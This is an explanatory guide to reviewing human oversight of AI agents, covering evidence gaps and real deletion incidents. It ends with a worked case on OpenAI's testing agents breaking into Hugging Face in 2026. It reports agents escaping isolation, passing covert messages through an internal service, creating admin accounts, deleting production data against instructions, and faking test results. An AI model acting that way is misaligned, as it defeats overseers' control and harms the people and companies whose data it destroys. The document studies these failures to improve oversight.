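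The inquiry could trace one false memory precisely. The ship's air controller supervisor recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The airliner did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Other crew members gave similar figures, and a message from the ship later that day contained the 7,800-foot figure, so their memories may not have been independent.

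Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and judged that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the officer who had passed it to the captain without checking his own console. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Investigators could not resolve this from the tapes because they could not recover what the captain had done at his console.

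The source of the "descending" report is still disputed. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, argues in his history *The Fog of War* that the report was true but concerned another aircraft. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet that was descending towards a distant aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew described the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this account some support. It shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474 at 448 knots, and crew members remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, when it was flying at about 380.

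One reply, in a U.S. Naval Institute article, is that the captain had announced his intention to shoot before the jet appeared under that number. That is a good argument about his first intention, but he then held fire until the airliner was about ten miles away, so a later report could still have influenced him.

The article also notes that Fogarty offered no opinion on whether the console operators were telling the truth. An officer standing behind the captain testified that he never saw signs that the aircraft was descending. He had warned that it might be commercial, and the captain had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

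Its most useful criticism is that Fogarty and his superiors focused on the pressure of the final minutes. The captain had helped create that pressure by racing towards the gunboats for half an hour and entering Iranian waters. The decision to fire looks more reasonable if an investigator asks only why it made sense at 9:54. Reviewers also need to ask why people made their earlier decisions.

### Cruise and the video that regulators may not have seen

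On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Regulators later accused Cruise of hiding the dragging, but the company said it had shown them the full video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and its GM parent companies. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected about 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, according to notes on its report by the software engineer Dan Luu.

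The messages were the best evidence of when people knew. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director wrote in a Slack channel with 77 members that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after first stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under it, and he replied that he believed so. By later that morning, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew. The interviews were much vaguer about timing. Two people remembered a discussion of the dragging in an online "war room" but could not say who had taken part or exactly when it happened.

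Interviews were more useful for explaining why nobody mentioned the dragging in the briefings. Staff had planned to play the 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. A later written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging because nobody had told the paralegal who submitted the report to include it.

To find out whether officials had seen the dragging, the investigators had to reconstruct each briefing on 3 October.

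| Briefing | How the video played | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the mayor, 10:05 | Reported connection problems | None |
| NHTSA, 10:30 | Froze or went black at key moments | None |
| California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol, 11:30 | Connection problems | None |
| City transport, police and fire departments, 15:30 | Played several times without trouble | Officials noticed it and asked about it |

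Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video each time but that connection problems had prevented it in three meetings. In the fourth, officials who had a clear view asked about the dragging, which suggests that officials in the other three meetings did not see it. NHTSA received the file that afternoon, but the motor vehicle department did not receive it until 13 October. Cruise's claim to have "shared" the video did not distinguish between sending the file, playing it and having someone see it.

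Quinn Emanuel's investigators did not interview any regulators, so they heard only Cruise's account of its meetings with them. They also did not interview two of Cruise's remote assistance operators, who had described the incident to an earlier internal review. One had seen and heard the impact, and the other had seen the car already pulling over. The investigators learned of these accounts only after Cruise had laid off many of its staff in December. One operator then declined an interview and the other did not respond. Reviewers should interview the people who oversaw the system before the company lays them off.

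Cruise said the report found that the evidence to date did not establish intent to mislead regulators in the briefings. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) pointed out that the law firm was still reviewing documents and had written almost nothing about GM's role, although GM had urged Cruise to mention the dragging in a later report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA.

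### What people risk by being candid

Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating by the time Quinn Emanuel's report appeared. Employees interviewed in those circumstances have good reason to answer narrowly. A person who says "I had a bad feeling about it" helps the investigator a great deal, but may also give a prosecutor evidence that they knew something was wrong.

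In the United States, *legal privilege* can keep interviews between a company's lawyers and its staff confidential, which encourages the company to investigate frankly. But the privilege usually belongs to the company, so its lawyers normally warn employees that the lawyers do not represent them and that the company may later disclose what they say. Confidentiality can also end in other ways. For example, Cruise (2024) noted in a filing that a judge had directed it to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a settlement motion.

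A witness's own lawyer may stop them from guessing. This protects the witness, but the investigator misses the hunches and half-formed beliefs they most want to hear. However, some people will not talk without a lawyer, so banning lawyers can lose more information than it gains. The NTSB lets a witness bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not answer for them.

Aviation protects people in several ways in return for candour. ICAO's rules require countries to reserve witness statements for the safety investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm. American law keeps the NTSB's reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots and others can report incidents short of an accident to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which removes their names. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation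 regulator will usually waive the penalty. The scheme's protections do not cover crimes. European rules stop employers from punishing staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

An insurer or AI company can copy part of this arrangement by promising in writing not to use interviews for discipline, listing the exceptions, and choosing interviewers from outside the handler's chain of command. If it later wants to discipline someone, it has to use other evidence. It can't promise that a court or regulator will never obtain the notes, and the interviewer should tell the handler so before the interview.

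## Testing rival explanations and recognising when the record cannot decide

Even with the logs, the replayed screen and the interviews, an investigator may find that several explanations fit the evidence. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to maintain its databases, and an overseer must approve every command that changes live data. The agent proposes a thirty-line command to clear out old test records, but line 26 would delete the table of current customer orders. The approval screen opens at 10:14:20, the overseer approves the command at 10:14:29, and the orders disappear.

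Nine seconds looks far too short for a careful check, but the overseer may never have had line 26 on the screen. They may also have overlooked it, mistaken it for another test table, or understood it and felt unable to refuse. The investigator needs to know what happened, and in what order, before weighing these possibilities.

### Joining the sources into one timeline

The shop has four sources: the agent's log, the approval system, the database log and a separate monitoring tool. Their entries are easy to join if all four contain the same request number. If the database log identifies each command only by time and account name, the investigator has to match entries by time and the wording of the command, and may confuse two similar commands from the same minute.

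In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes that all records share a small set of fields, including the record's own identifier, who acted, the version of the policy in force and the identifiers of related records. In Brömme's example, an approval record lists the identifiers of a related discussion and a related action by the agent. The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on a working system.

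Matching records can also reveal missing ones. Brömme suggests calculating coverage by dividing the number of expected records found by the total number expected. Suppose the software that passes commands to the shop's database handled 50 commands that needed approval last week, and the approval log has entries for 47 of them. Coverage is 94%, and the investigator has to explain why three commands have no entry. The figure of 50 has to come from outside the approval log, because counting only that log's entries would give 47 out of 47.

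Clocks cause more trouble. The shop's monitoring tool logged a warning at 10:13:49 that the agent had connected to live data. That seems to be 40 seconds before the approval, which would suggest that the overseer ignored a warning. But if the two systems' clocks may differ by up to 90 seconds in either direction, the possible range is wide:

- Earliest: 40 + 90 = 130 seconds before the approval
- Latest: 40 − 90 = −50, or 50 seconds *after* the approval

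The investigator therefore can't say that the warning came first. The nine-second gap between the screen opening and the approval is much more reliable, because the same clock timed both events.

An event that appears in both logs can narrow the range. Suppose both systems recorded the agent logging in, at 10:12:05 by the approval system's clock and 10:12:31 by the monitoring tool's. The monitoring clock was then 26 seconds ahead of the approval clock, and the warning came about 66 seconds before the approval. A second shared event later in the morning would show whether the difference stayed the same. Cause and effect can also settle the order without any clock. If the overseer's chat message quotes the warning and the approval mentions that message, the warning came first. Once the order is known, the investigator still has to find out whether the warning reached the overseer's screen.

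Investigators of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada faced this problem on a much larger scale. Modern Power Systems reported that time stamps from different areas did not necessarily agree, because some clocks were not calibrated to the national standard and some computers had fallen behind in recording events. A backlog is harder to correct than a wrong clock because the delay varies with the computer's load, so investigators can't subtract a fixed number of seconds.

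The timeline also needs the versions of the model, the approval software and the agent's tools at each point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that the result of rerunning an AI system can depend on its model version, settings, random seed, retrieved documents and tools, and on which of several models the provider sent the request to. If any of these has changed, a different answer in a rerun is weak evidence about what happened in the original run.

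Overseers may also use a different version of the system from everyone else. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal testing missed three faults in Claude Code, its coding agent, because staff were using a different set-up from customers. An investigator who recorded only the public version would have wrongly assumed that those staff could see the faults.

### Four explanations of a wrong approval

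With the timeline in place, the investigator can list what would support each explanation and what would count against it.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not displayed:** line 26 never appeared on the screen | A screen recording without the line | A question about the line before the approval |
| **Not noticed:** the line appeared, but the overseer missed it | Other overseers miss it in a blind test | A click on the line, or a note that mentions it |
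| **Misjudged:** the overseer noticed the line but thought it was harmless | A reason written at the time, such as "test tables only" | A message to a colleague expressing alarm |
| **Unable to refuse:** the overseer recognised the danger but felt they had to approve | A message such as "I don't like this, but we're late" | Several recent refusals that managers accepted |

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) works in much the same way. Its investigators develop several hypotheses and weigh the evidence for and against each. According to the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, they also test each suspected factor for existence and influence. In the shop's case, they would test for existence by checking whether the screen hid line 26, and for influence by judging whether the overseer would probably have refused if the line had been visible. An overseer who approves everything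 would have approved anyway, so a badly designed screen may have made no difference.

More than one explanation can be true, because the screen may have hidden the line from someone who would not have dared to refuse anyway. Keeping "something else" on the list is also useful, because a colleague may have clicked the button or the agent may have changed the command after the approval.

### Nine seconds and a missing scroll

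Putting rough numbers on the explanations helps an investigator find out which evidence matters. Using *Bayes' rule*, the investigator multiplies each explanation's starting probability by its *likelihood*, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. They then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The figures for the shop are invented, and they assume that exactly one of the four explanations is true.

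| | Not displayed | Not noticed | Misjudged | Unable to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of approval after 9 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Probability after the 9 seconds** | **33%** | **33%** | **13%** | **20%** |
| Likelihood of a presentation record with no scroll | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Probability after the presentation record** | **90%** | **5%** | **2%** | **3%** |

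An overseer who saw nothing alarming might well approve within nine seconds. If half of this overseer's approvals of harmless commands were about that quick, 0.5 is a reasonable likelihood. Someone who noticed a deletion would pause to think more often, so the likelihood is only 0.2. Someone who felt they had no choice might pause a little less.

The first calculation gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 each for "not displayed" and "not noticed", 0.05 for "misjudged" and 0.075 for "unable to refuse". These add up to 0.375, so "not displayed" and "not noticed" each have a probability of 0.125 ÷ 0.375, or 33%. The short time makes it less likely that the overseer noticed the danger, but we can't use it to tell whether the line was hidden or overlooked.

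The investigator then finds a presentation record. It shows that the screen displayed only the first 20 lines and that the overseer would have had to scroll to see line 26. It records no scrolling. The probability of "not displayed" rises to 90%. The other explanations keep a small probability because the recorder may have missed a scroll, or the overseer may have read the whole command earlier in a chat message.

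Changing the assumptions shows how much the conclusion depends on each one. If the investigator had started with only 10% for "not displayed" and 30% for each of the others, the final figure would still be 75%. The short time and the missing scroll may partly be the same evidence, since people who don't scroll finish sooner. Leaving out the nine seconds avoids counting that evidence twice and gives 86%.

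The reliability of the recorder matters far more. If it misses half of all scrolls, the likelihood of finding no recorded scroll under the other explanations rises from 0.05 to about 0.5, and the probability of "not displayed" ends at only 47%. The investigator's time is therefore best spent scrolling through the same page with a mouse, a touchpad and the keyboard to check whether the recorder logs each scroll.

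These percentages are useful for the investigator's own reasoning but look misleadingly exact in a published finding. Two careful people could easily choose different likelihoods.

### Gaps that leave explanations undecided

Without the presentation record, the shop's investigator would have been left with 33%, 33%, 13% and 20%. Similar gaps recur in many reviews.

| Gap | Symptom | What it leaves undecided |
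|---|---|---|
| No presentation record | The log has the full command, but nobody can produce the screen | Not displayed or not noticed |
| No reason | The entry contains only "approved" | Not noticed, misjudged or unable to refuse |
| Shared accounts | One login approves commands from two places at once | All four, because the investigator doesn't know whose screen and judgement to examine |
| Unsynchronised clocks | A reply has an earlier time than the message it answers | Whether a warning came too late to be displayed, or came in time and the overseer missed or dismissed it |
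| Undocumented authority | Staff and managers disagree about who could refuse | Misjudged or unable to refuse |
| Decisions made in calls or chat | An approval follows seconds after a call that nobody noted down | All four, because the overseer may have heard about the danger, or received an order, away from the screen |
| A model that cannot be rerun | The same input gives a different answer, or the provider has withdrawn the version | Not displayed or not noticed, if the model wrote the summary on the screen and nobody saved it |
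| Evidence withheld for privacy | Staff may not open the conversation, or the copy has passages blacked out | Often all four, depending on what the withheld part contains |
| More data than people can read | Millions of entries, and a search that used words chosen after the outcome | Any explanation whose evidence may lie in the unread part |

Records that have expired or that another company refuses to hand over leave the same uncertainties as records that never existed.

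Disagreements about authority may have no single answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that incidents between people and agents can leave several "realities" instead of one truth. For example, a manager and an overseer may sincerely disagree about whether refusals were welcome. The investigator can check how managers reacted to earlier refusals, but should report both beliefs, because the overseer acted on what they believed.

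When there are too many records to read, an investigator can use a random sample to estimate how often something happened. If none of 300 randomly chosen messages mentions pressure to approve, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all the messages do. But in a collection as large as the nearly 2.1 million pages that Cigna produced in its lawsuit, 1% is about 21,000 pages. A random sample is therefore a poor way to find the one message that explains a single decision. Reading everything the overseer received in the hour before the approval is better for that.

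### Replit, Cursor and DataTalks.Club

Three real deletions by coding agents show how these gaps affect public accounts. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

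None of the four explanations fits this case well, because by Lemkin's account the agent never asked him to approve the deletion. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he recalls telling the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to do what it did. An investigator has to establish that an overseer approved something before asking why they did.

Much of the public explanation for the deletion comes from the agent's own messages, in which it wrote that it had panicked when queries came back empty. A language model can produce a plausible explanation on request, so these messages are weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion. The agent had reportedly produced fake test results too, so an investigator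 should prefer logs that the agent could not write to.

Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* (2025) appropriately uses "reportedly" when describing the deletion, the fake data and the loss.

There is even less evidence about Cursor, an AI coding tool. In a post on the company's forum, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd (2025) described asking for help with a web demo on 13 August. The tool then ran a command to delete the user's entire home directory "without warning or confirmation". The Mac's built-in protections blocked some of the deletions, but the user lost personal documents and had no recent Time Machine backup.

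A forum reply advised against using "auto-run", which lets the agent run commands without asking, anywhere the agent could damage personal files. The thread doesn't establish whether the user had switched it on. If they had, nobody was reviewing individual commands. If they hadn't, either the tool skipped its confirmation step, or the user confirmed the command and didn't realise it or later forgot. A copy of the settings from that afternoon would have ruled out at least one of these possibilities, but nobody had posted one when the thread closed automatically, 22 days after the last reply.

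In another thread, *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, the user did agree when the agent described a problem and offered to fix it. The agent then deleted about 128 GB of files. According to the agent's later account, faulty quotation marks had split a folder's path in two, so the command deleted far more than intended. If so, most people might not have noticed the danger even if the screen had shown the whole command. The investigator would need to know whether the screen listed the folders that the command would actually delete.

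A dangerous command can also be visible but easy to miss. Willison (2025) quotes a command that Claude Code ran in a December 2025 case. It listed three ordinary project folders to delete, followed by the two characters `~/`, which stand for the user's whole home directory.

The best evidence comes from the third incident, because the overseer wrote a detailed account. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for free data courses. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Claude Code deleted the platform's database on the night of 26 February 2026, along with two and a half years of students' work. He had asked the agent to set up another website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists the services it manages, and Grigorev had left this file on his old computer.

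Grigorev noticed the first problem when Terraform began to create a long list of services that already existed. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to his new computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would use Terraform to destroy everything Terraform had created, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that made sense and let it continue.

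Two of the explanations apply to different steps. Grigorev did not notice the agent unpacking the archive, and he misjudged the destroy command, believing it would remove only the duplicates. But his account does not establish whether the unpacking was clearly visible on his screen, so "not displayed" remains possible for that step. "Unable to refuse" is unlikely, since he owned the project and had stopped the agent shortly before.

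Grigorev wrote the post after he knew the outcome, and his timeline gives only approximate times, so reviewers can't tell from it how long he had to stop the destroy command after the agent announced it. They could probably work that out from the agent's session log and Amazon's record of the deletion request. He also mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's own confirmation prompt. Amazon restored the database after 24 hours, and Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

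### Having logs and having answers

People often assume that if they have a log, they can answer questions about a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls this the "container fallacy". The model divides the evidence about an agent's action into seven parts:

- who acted, and on whose authority
- which policy applied
- what the agent had permission to do
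- what information it received
- how it reasoned
- what it did
- what state it left behind

For each part, the method asks whether the surviving records supply the answer fully, partly or not at all.

Solozobov tried the method on 140 invented scenarios. Average completeness ranged from 53.6%, for several agents working across separate systems, to 100%, for conventional software with a single decision point. A reviewer who committed the fallacy by accepting any well-formed record of an agent's execution would have been satisfied in every scenario, but the evidence fully established who acted and with whose authority in only 19.3% of them.

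The paper describes its scope as "implementation behaviour, not external validation". That caution is justified because Solozobov devised both the scenarios and the scoring rules, and no one independent judged the results. The figures show that the method runs as designed, but they don't measure how complete real companies' records are.

Solozobov also scored the Replit, Cursor and DataTalks.Club incidents from public sources, and all three came out at 57.1%. Two parts were fully available (who acted and what the agent did), two were partly available and counted as half, and two were missing (the policy and the permissions). The agent's reasoning, which nobody could read, counted as fully available:

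(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7 = 57.1%

Solozobov gives full marks for unreadable reasoning because an investigator can examine the agent's permissions instead. But in these three incidents the permissions are missing from the record too. Without those marks, the score would be 43%. The score is also coarse because it treats Grigorev's long account and a short post by an anonymous Cursor user as equally complete.

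None of the seven parts covers what a human approver had on the screen, which is the most serious omission for a review of oversight. Scenarios in which a person approved the agent's actions scored well, at 94.3% within one system and 79.3% across several, partly because the approval identified someone responsible. The online shop could score 94.3% and still be unable to tell whether its overseer missed line 26 or was never shown it.

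Solozobov's five-level scale rates the evidence that a deployed system can produce. The rating for a question is the lowest level among the parts that the question depends on, since an average could hide a single gap that matters. Reviewers should do the same, starting from the question they need to answer.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Sometimes the evidence exists but investigators are not allowed to look at it. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's staff were slow to find the faults.

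To protect users' privacy, Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read their conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits kept engineers from examining the failed conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

Engineers at Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints to particular changes in the system. The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how requests were spread across servers made the first fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

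Rerunning the model did not help much with one of the faults, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. A successful rerun was therefore poor evidence that a user's complaint was mistaken.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay the privacy limits caused. Anthropic gives no estimate, and describes its reliance on unreliable quality tests as a more fundamental problem. Both "not displayed" and "misjudged" seem to apply to the overseers in this case, the staff monitoring the models' quality. They could not open many of the failed conversations, and at first they struggled to distinguish the complaints they did receive from ordinary grumbling.

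An investigator who faces similar limits can ask affected users for permission to read their conversations, or have one authorised person open the restricted record and answer a narrow question, such as whether the error was visible in it. Either would reveal less about users than giving a whole team access.

In the postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that one of the faults affected the model Haiku 3.5. It wrote only that the same fault "could have" affected some requests to Sonnet 4, because engineers could not reproduce it there. They reversed the change on Sonnet 4 anyway.

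### Wording a finding

Reviewers can grade each finding as established, probable or undetermined. A finding is *established* if a record made at the time and a second, independent source both support it, and no serious alternative remains. It is *probable* if it is much more likely than not, but a named alternative is still possible. It is *undetermined* if no explanation is that likely.

"Probable" needs a definition, because readers attach very different numbers to the word. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines it as a likelihood of more than 66%. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) compares this with the standard of more than 50% used in Australian coroners' inquests and civil cases. The shop's 90% for "not displayed" is probable by the ATSB's definition. Before the presentation record was found, the two explanations tied at 33% were undetermined.

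In the shop's case, the findings might read:

| Grade | Finding |
|---|---|
| Established | "The approval screen displayed lines 1 to 20 when it opened. Line 26 was visible only after scrolling." |
| Probable | "The overseer probably approved the command without having seen line 26. The recorder logged no scroll, but we cannot exclude that the overseer had read the command elsewhere." |
| Undetermined | "We could not determine whether the monitoring tool's warning came before the approval. The two clocks may have differed by up to 90 seconds, and we found no event that appeared in both logs." |

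The finding about the screen would need a second source, such as a test of the same version of the page. The undetermined finding lists the missing evidence without claiming that the overseer "ignored" the warning. Someone who later finds an event recorded in both logs can then reopen the question.

Ordinary phrases can obscure what the record shows. "The overseer failed to notice line 26" implies that the line was on the screen. "There is no evidence that the overseer saw line 26" could mean either that a good recording shows they didn't see it or that nobody recorded the screen. Solozobov handles this by describing each incident in two parts, first what the public record establishes and then the paper's inferences from it.

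A long chain of causes can be unlikely as a whole even when each link is likely. Suppose it is 70% likely that a budget cut led to the poor screen design, 70% likely that the design then kept the overseer from seeing line 26, and 70% likely that the overseer would have refused if they had seen it. Each link passes the ATSB's test, but the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A review should not conclude from these links that the budget cut probably caused the loss of the orders.

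The ATSB told a committee of the Parliament of Australia that it judges factors "link by link" because its concern is future safety, not responsibility for a past event. This is reasonable for a review aimed at prevention, since a budget that leads to bad screens is worth correcting even if its part in one incident is uncertain. But readers looking for someone to blame can easily mistake such a factor for the cause, so the report should state how likely each link is and what it connects.

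Reviewers can still make a recommendation when a finding is undetermined. Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault there, and the shop can synchronise its clocks without knowing whether the warning came in time. Disciplining the overseer for ignoring that warning would be much harder to justify, because it may have arrived 50 seconds after they approved the command.

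## A worked case: what OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for a way to pass the evaluation, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

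OpenAI's staff had come across related behaviour by agents at least three times before the intrusion, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A reviewer would want to know what information those staff had and why the testing continued.

The main public source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, released a separate investigation the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the other is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both are mostly about the agents. OpenAI devotes a few short passages to what its staff did before the intrusion, and says it is still reviewing how it responds when models act against their developers' intentions.

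### What the public record contains

Most of the staff's timeline concerns Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that supplied agents with software packages. Agents had used it as a message board to leave notes for one another.

| Date | What staff were shown | What they understood | What they decided | What the public record omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | Not stated | Which team it was, how it noticed, whom it told, and whether the June responders ever heard |
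| 27 June | An alert about a *port sweep*, in which a program checks many machines for open connections | That an ExploitGym run was the source, and apparently that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The alert's wording and severity, who was consulted, who made the final decision, and the reason |
| 5–6 July | An alert after Artifactory crashed, then signs of unauthorised administrator control | That someone or something had taken over Artifactory; leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages | To take Artifactory offline, rebuild it and block the known weaknesses | Who the leaders were, and whether they had the June case in front of them |
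| 7 July | Not stated | Not stated | To restart the evaluations | Who approved it, on what evidence and on what conditions |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | That ExploitGym was the source, but not that Hugging Face was involved | To stop the runs | When someone first opened the alert, and who ordered the stop |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, then Hugging Face's replies | That OpenAI's agents were probably behind the intrusion | To block ExploitGym completely and inform Hugging Face | The exact times of the messages between the companies |

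The record has the least detail for the earliest dates, when a different decision could have prevented the most harm. That is partly normal, because people write more once someone has declared an incident. OpenAI may also hold tickets and chat messages that it has not published.

Anyone reviewing these decisions would also ask for the rota to see how many people were on duty and how senior they were, since the dates fell on or just before weekends. 27 June was a Saturday, although the alert may have arrived on Friday evening in California. 5 July was the Sunday after Independence Day, and the alert on 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning, California time. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing, and the dates alone aren't evidence that it was short-staffed.

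### The observation in late May

OpenAI devotes one sentence to what its team saw in May. The team noticed the behaviour around 26 May, when agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. This was about six weeks before the intrusion.

OpenAI states only that the team observed the behaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), interprets this as a decision not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. That may be what happened, but the team could also have reported the behaviour to a manager who did nothing, or treated it as a fault in one task and fixed that.

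It may not have been obvious that anything was wrong, because OpenAI allowed some training runs to use the internet through a controlled service and barred others. Someone who saw an agent online would have had to check that run's settings to know whether it was allowed. OpenAI now calls this run's access "disallowed" but doesn't say whether the team knew that at the time.

Staff who notice something in passing leave less of a record than staff who answer an alert, because no system opens a ticket for what they noticed. An investigator would have to search the team's chat channels for messages from late May, then check whether any of the June responders belonged to those channels.

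### Four explanations for 27 June

OpenAI's description of 27 June is ambiguous on an important point. The company says responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. Responders may have worked out that day that agents were exchanging messages. Or they may have traced the activity only to the evaluation, and whoever wrote the report added the message board later. The first reading is more natural, and Mowshowitz adopts it. A ticket written on 27 June would show which reading is correct.

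Responders apparently missed two administrator accounts that agents had created on Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI writes that responders in the 5 July investigation were "this time finding" an unauthorised user, which implies that nobody had found one in June. Reviewers therefore need to test the four explanations of a wrong approval (the information was not displayed, it was not noticed, it was misjudged, or the approver could not refuse) separately for the messages and the accounts.

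| Explanation | The agents' messages | The administrator accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Not displayed** | Unlikely, if responders identified the message board that day | Open, since an alert about a port sweep may not have pointed to the accounts |
| **Not noticed** | Unlikely, for the same reason | Open, since responders may have had a list of accounts on the screen and missed the new ones |
| **Misjudged** | The best fit | Unlikely, as there is no sign that anyone saw the accounts |
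| **Unable to refuse** | Open | Relevant only if someone saw them |

On-call staff might have misjudged the messages because ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so a security alert during a run may seem to be a response to the evaluation itself. Tracing the activity to OpenAI's own test would also have reassured the responders if their main concern was an attack from outside. These are guesses, because OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but they are worth testing in an interview.

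Writing about incidents in general, OpenAI says that agents' behaviour can take new forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder who sees no intruder and a safety researcher who never sees the alert could both do their jobs correctly while the run continues.

On-call staff may also have lacked the power to stop the run. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say. After the incident, OpenAI announced tools for stopping evaluations quickly and clearer rules on who may pause a run. This suggests that authority or tools were lacking in June, but only weakly, because companies often tighten many controls at once after a serious incident.

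*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, describes warning signs as "missed". That word doesn't fit 27 June well, because the monitoring tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and gave advice. A better alarm alone might therefore not have helped.

Every public statement about 27 June comes from OpenAI's later account, so nothing about the staff's reasoning that day can be treated as established. A careful finding might read: "Responders probably knew that agents were exchanging messages, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. We could not determine why they gave this advice, or whether they had the authority to stop the run."

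### What the leaders lacked in July

Eight days later, heavy use by the agents had crashed Artifactory. Responders found the administrator accounts and other signs of a takeover and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 the next morning.

OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. If responders had identified the board on 27 June, some people at OpenAI knew about it while the leaders deciding what to do in July did not. Either the information did not reach those leaders, or it reached them in a form they did not understand.

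Mowshowitz concludes that the June responders alerted nobody above them, but OpenAI's report does not state this. The responders could have written a ticket that nobody opened, told a manager outside the July response, or mentioned "agents leaving notes" in a long summary of a network problem. An investigator could compare the June ticket with the leaders' July briefing. If the ticket mentioned messages and the briefing did not, someone left that information out.

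The speed of the rebuild may also have contributed. Staff with a broken service and a known flaw to fix tend to concentrate on those, and rebuilding Artifactory erased the live message board as a side effect. But OpenAI had preserved the old version's storage, so an investigator with access could probably read many of the messages as they stood in early July and judge how much anyone who looked would have understood.

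The decision to restart gets even less attention than the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's report mentions only that evaluations resumed on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI approved the restart, but doesn't name who approved it. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet about three hours later, at 00:06.

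On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, which was some evidence that the repairs had worked. If the person who approved the restart saw those results, the decision looks more reasonable. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked them.

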